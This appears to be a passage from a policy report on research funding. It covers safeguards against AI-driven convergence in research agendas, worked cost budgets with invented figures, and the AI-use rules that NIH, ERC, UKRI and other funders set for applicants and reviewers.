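The staff can start by listing, for each safeguard, the AI systems and base models it uses, the data and papers it relies on, where its people trained and who pays them. They then cross out one entry at a time, as if it had failed, and ask which safeguards would still work. If losing a single AI system would disable both the replication and the review, the funder should switch one of them to a different system.

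A list will miss whatever people don't disclose, such as a reviewer's private use of a chatbot, though reviews sometimes contain clues. *Twice-Told Critiques* reports that AI reviewers took more than half of their criticisms from papers' appendices. In sampled ICLR reviews, the share of criticisms drawn from appendices rose from 11.3% for the 2026 conference to 27.6% for the 2027 one, which suggests that more reviewers are relying on AI.

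Planted errors are a more direct test. Suppose the staff mix 40 claims that specialists know to be wrong with 200 sound ones, then ask the replication team and the reviewers separately which claims they would want rechecked. The replication team misses 12 of the 40 errors and the reviewers miss 10. If their misses were independent, about three errors would be missed by both groups (12 × 10/40). If both groups miss the same eight, the probability that they would share at least that many by chance is below one in 1,000.

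Some errors are hard for everybody to spot, so the overlap alone doesn't prove that the two groups depend on the same AI system. The staff should repeat the test with new errors of similar difficulty and have the reviewers work in a supervised room without AI. If the overlap falls to about the level expected by chance, the AI system is probably the cause. If it stays high, the two groups may have the same training, and the funder should look for reviewers elsewhere.

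### A budget for a separable problem

Suppose the funder divides its $20 million between the two problems described earlier, spending $4 million on eight projects about the ceramic's heating schedule and $16 million on 32 projects about the choice of electrolyte family. The figures for losses, costs and success rates in both budgets are invented.

There is a 30% chance that the recommended heating schedule rests on an error the AI system learned from the literature. If it does, factories would lose $1 million before going back to their old schedule, so the average loss is $300,000. The funder can have another factory test the schedule with different instruments. This costs $60,000 and catches 80% of such errors, but it takes a month, which costs manufacturers $40,000. A second AI system costs $20,000, mostly for people's time, and catches 25% of such errors with no significant delay.

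| Choice | Money spent | Delay | Total average cost | Total if replication catches only 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | $0 | None | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Second AI system | $20,000 | None | $245,000 | $245,000 |
| Replication | $60,000 | One month | $160,000 | $280,000 |
| Both | $80,000 | One month | $165,000 | $255,000 |

The totals include the costs of the safeguards, the delay and the errors that get through. Replication alone is the cheapest choice, because it leaves so few errors that adding the second AI system would cost more than it saved. The funder should switch to the second system alone if replication proves half as effective as assumed, but the same shortfall in the second system wouldn't change the choice.

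None of these choices requires the funder to give up a whole project, but an AI-free project would replace one of the eight. Because AI is good at screening, the funder might forgo results worth $150,000. Convergence does little harm on a problem like this, so the AI-free project would prevent perhaps $50,000 of losses. The funder should leave it out of this budget.

### A budget for a tangled problem with irreversible choices

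Neglect is the main danger in choosing an electrolyte family. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the AI-drafted agenda omits a family that would have proved best. If it does, the people and equipment will be gone by the time anyone notices, and the loss will be $40 million. The expected loss is therefore $12 million.

An adversarial review finds the omission half the time, in which case the director funds the missing family directly. The review costs $30,000 in people's time and delays the disputed projects by two months, which costs another $270,000. With the same odds as in the earlier examples, an AI-free project has a 5% chance of covering the missing family, which would prevent the loss. It also has a 7% chance of finding a usable material, compared with 10% for an ordinary project. If a usable material is worth $6 million, running an AI-free project instead of an ordinary one costs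 $180,000 on average.

| Choice | Delay to disputed projects | Ordinary projects forgone | Usable materials forgone | Total average cost | Total if the review is half as effective | Total if AI-free projects are half as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | None | 0 | 0 | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| Review | Two months | 0 | 0 | $6.3 million | $9.3 million | $6.3 million |
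| 8 AI-free projects | None | 8 | 0.24 | $9.4 million | $9.4 million | $11.2 million |
| Review and 8 AI-free projects | Two months | 8 | 0.24 | $5.7 million | $7.7 million | $6.6 million |
| Review and 20 AI-free projects | Two months | 20 | 0.60 | $6.1 million | $7.1 million | $7.5 million |

The funder should combine the review with eight AI-free projects. If the review finds only a quarter of omissions, the funder should increase the number of AI-free projects to 20, because more omissions will remain for them to find. If each AI-free project has only a 2.5% chance of covering the missing family, the review alone is cheaper.

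These choices depend on the loss being permanent. If the funder could recover from a wrong choice for $4 million, the review alone would bring the total to $0.9 million, and adding eight AI-free projects would raise it to $2.1 million. The totals also assume that the review and the channel miss different things. If the applicants trained in the same laboratories as the reviewers and could cover only families that the review would find anyway, the combination would cost $7.7 million, more than the review alone.

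This budget should also pay for an independent replication of any claim on which many of the 32 projects depend.

### Why single institutions pay too little

The whole field would bear the $40 million loss, but the battery funder alone would pay for the safeguards. If the funder bears only a quarter of the loss, its average loss without safeguards is $3 million, and the review reduces its total cost to $1.8 million. Adding eight AI-free projects would raise that to $2.7 million, so a funder that counted only its own costs would drop those projects, even though the field would be better off with them.

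Researchers have a similar incentive to stay close to familiar work. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied applications to two large US government funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had every proposal from two universities, funded or rejected, and the public summaries of all awards from both agencies. They estimated AI use from the wording of each summary and measured how far the summary was, on average, from the work the same agency had funded the year before.

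Proposals with more AI use were closer to recently funded work, even when Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same researcher. Among NIH awards, high AI use was associated with being about 4 percentile points less distinctive than low use. Among NIH submissions, it was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. High-use NIH awards also led to about 5% more papers, but not to significantly more highly cited ones. An NIH applicant may therefore gain by using AI even if the agency ends up with a narrower set of projects.

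At the NSF, AI use was also associated with less distinctive proposals but not with success, so the private gain isn't universal. The study can't show that AI caused any of these differences, since researchers might use it more on projects that are already conventional. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, the average distance barely changed, so smoother prose alone doesn't explain the difference.

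Funders can share the cost of diversity. If four funders each bear a quarter of the $40 million loss and have already paid for a review, eight AI-free projects cost each funder $360,000 and save it about $500,000 on average. All four gain if they all pay, but each would gain more if only the other three paid. They therefore need a binding agreement, perhaps one in which each funder takes responsibility for a different neglected family and reports its spending to the others.

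### Rules that funders already apply

Most current rules on AI in grant applications manage the volume of applications or protect confidentiality. Some reduce narrowing as a side effect.

Since September 2025, NIH (2025) has accepted only six applications a year from each investigator, because it had evidence that AI had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 in a single round. The limit affects few people, since NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) reports that only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six in 2024. It addresses none of the five failures, because thousands of investigators can still each submit a proposal similar to the others.

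Applications have kept rising. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports more than 35,000 under review for the January 2027 round, up from the previous record of 33,640. NIH is therefore continuing a measure it adopted after a lapse in government funding, under which most review meetings discuss only 30–35% of applications instead of about half. Applications in the middle third can still be funded without discussion, but a reviewer who sees promise in an unusual one has less chance to persuade colleagues.

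NIH also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed, because it doesn't regard them as the applicant's original ideas. If it detects AI after making an award, it can suspend or end the grant. NIH (2026) has since added this rule and the six-application limit to its general policy statement. The originality rule partly guards against convergence, but NIH relies on technology that detects AI-generated content, so an applicant who takes a question from a chatbot and writes the proposal herself will probably escape detection.

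European funders are more permissive towards applicants. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, recognises that researchers use AI to generate ideas but holds them fully responsible for the result (ERC, 2023, updated March 2026). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes Britain's seven research councils, expects applicants to declare substantial uses, such as developing hypotheses. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, a declaration won't affect the assessment, and assessors must not speculate about whether an applicant used AI. Wellcome, a large health charity, also requires declarations, with some exceptions (*Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process*).

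Neither the ERC's position nor a duty to declare AI use guards against convergence. But a funder could use declarations to help measure it, by comparing the topics of applicants who used AI for ideas with those of applicants who didn't. Under a rule like UKRI's, assessors couldn't police an AI-free channel, so the battery funder would need a separate rule for its channel and staff to enforce it.

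Like NIH, the ERC is struggling with demand. Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures* reports that proposals for many calls have grown by more than 30% a year. In April 2026 the ERC announced tighter limits on reapplying, but it withdrew most of them after researchers objected (ERC, 2026). Under the remaining rules, low scores in recent competitions still exclude applicants from many of the 2027 calls. These exclusions ease the burden on reviewers but don't guard against narrowing. They may even discourage unusual proposals, because a researcher whose idea the panel dislikes can also lose her next chance to apply.

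### Rules for reviewers, and their cost

The reviewer rules do more for diversity, because they help keep an AI-assisted panel from undermining an AI-free channel. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) forbids reviewers to use AI to judge a proposal's merit, draft a review or summarise the proposal in place of reading it, even on a private computer. Reviewers may use AI to improve their wording or look up general information. UKRI allows assessors to use it only to refine language, and NIH bars reviewers from using it for their critiques. CSF's *Policy on the usage of AI by reviewers* applies the ERC's rule to papers submitted to a computer security conference. These rules also partly guard against loss of expertise, since reviewers have to keep reading and judging for themselves.

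The ERC also forbids reviewers from asking AI whether they have missed an important point. A reviewer who has already written her own objections could use this check with little risk to her independence. The battery funder could allow it at that stage and require her to keep the versions from before and after the check.

Bans can also slow review. According to *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), decisions in major funding schemes now often take more than 18 months, and letting applicants but not reviewers use AI risks even longer waits or worse reviews. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) cites a personal communication that researchers decline nine in ten of UKRI's review requests. It also describes a funder that rejects a proposal without full review only if an AI system and two human reviewers all judge it weak.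 This can save time and still protect unusual proposals, provided the two reviewers decide before seeing the AI system's verdict.

UKRI is introducing changes from October 2026 that include a trial comparing AI's conclusions about past applications with its panels' decisions. Close agreement wouldn't show that the AI treats unusual ideas fairly, because it might reproduce the panels' preferences. UKRI could learn more by having outside specialists judge the applications where the AI and the panel disagreed, without telling them either verdict. UKRI also plans to interview applicants for higher-risk awards, and it bans AI during interviews. Interviewers could detect some loss of expertise by asking applicants to diagnose a failed experiment.

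The Estonian Research Council also plans to test AI evaluation of applications. Mari Moora of the University of Tartu warns in ERR News' *Prorector* that researchers may tailor applications to what they think the system will score highly. That would add to convergence even if the system evaluated every application accurately, because researchers would drop their unusual ideas before applying.

### What to require, and when to change it

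Funders could go beyond existing declarations by asking applicants to state who chose the research question and which AI system, if any, suggested it. They could also require panels to record their judgments before consulting AI. Laboratories could keep dated lists of questions that people wrote without AI help. They could also record the version of each AI system they used and keep its complete logs.

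Journals receive papers after researchers have chosen their questions, but they influence what researchers expect to be able to publish. They could accept some studies based on the question and method, before the results are known, so that a finding that the popular coating does nothing is as likely to be published as a finding that it works. They could also ask for logs of the experiments an AI agent abandoned. A single journal that requires this may lose papers to less demanding rivals, so the journals in a field should adopt such rules together.

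The battery funder should decide in advance what would make it change each safeguard. The thresholds below are starting points, and the staff should adjust them once they have a few years of records.

| Safeguard | Tighten or enlarge it when | Cut it back when |
|---|---|---|
| Several AI systems | All of them omit a question that specialists would fund | One system adds no worthwhile question in two rounds |
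| AI-free channel | It keeps producing worthwhile questions that the AI draft lacks, or too few young researchers are learning a skill unique to the field | It produces no such question in three rounds |
| Independent replication | Failures rise among results chosen at random | Two different methods have confirmed a claim, or no funded project depends on it any longer |
| Adversarial review | Reviewers fail to restore topics that the staff deleted as a test | They restore those topics, and the real agenda has needed no important change for three years |

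A safeguard that has found nothing for several years may be unnecessary or may have stopped working, so the staff should test it with planted errors or omissions before cutting it. They should also repeat the check for shared dependence whenever a vendor replaces its base model or most applicants start using the same system.

When the staff cut a safeguard, they should consider how hard it would be to restore. They can cancel a second AI system and subscribe again a month later, but they should reduce the AI-free channel in stages because it would be harder to restore.
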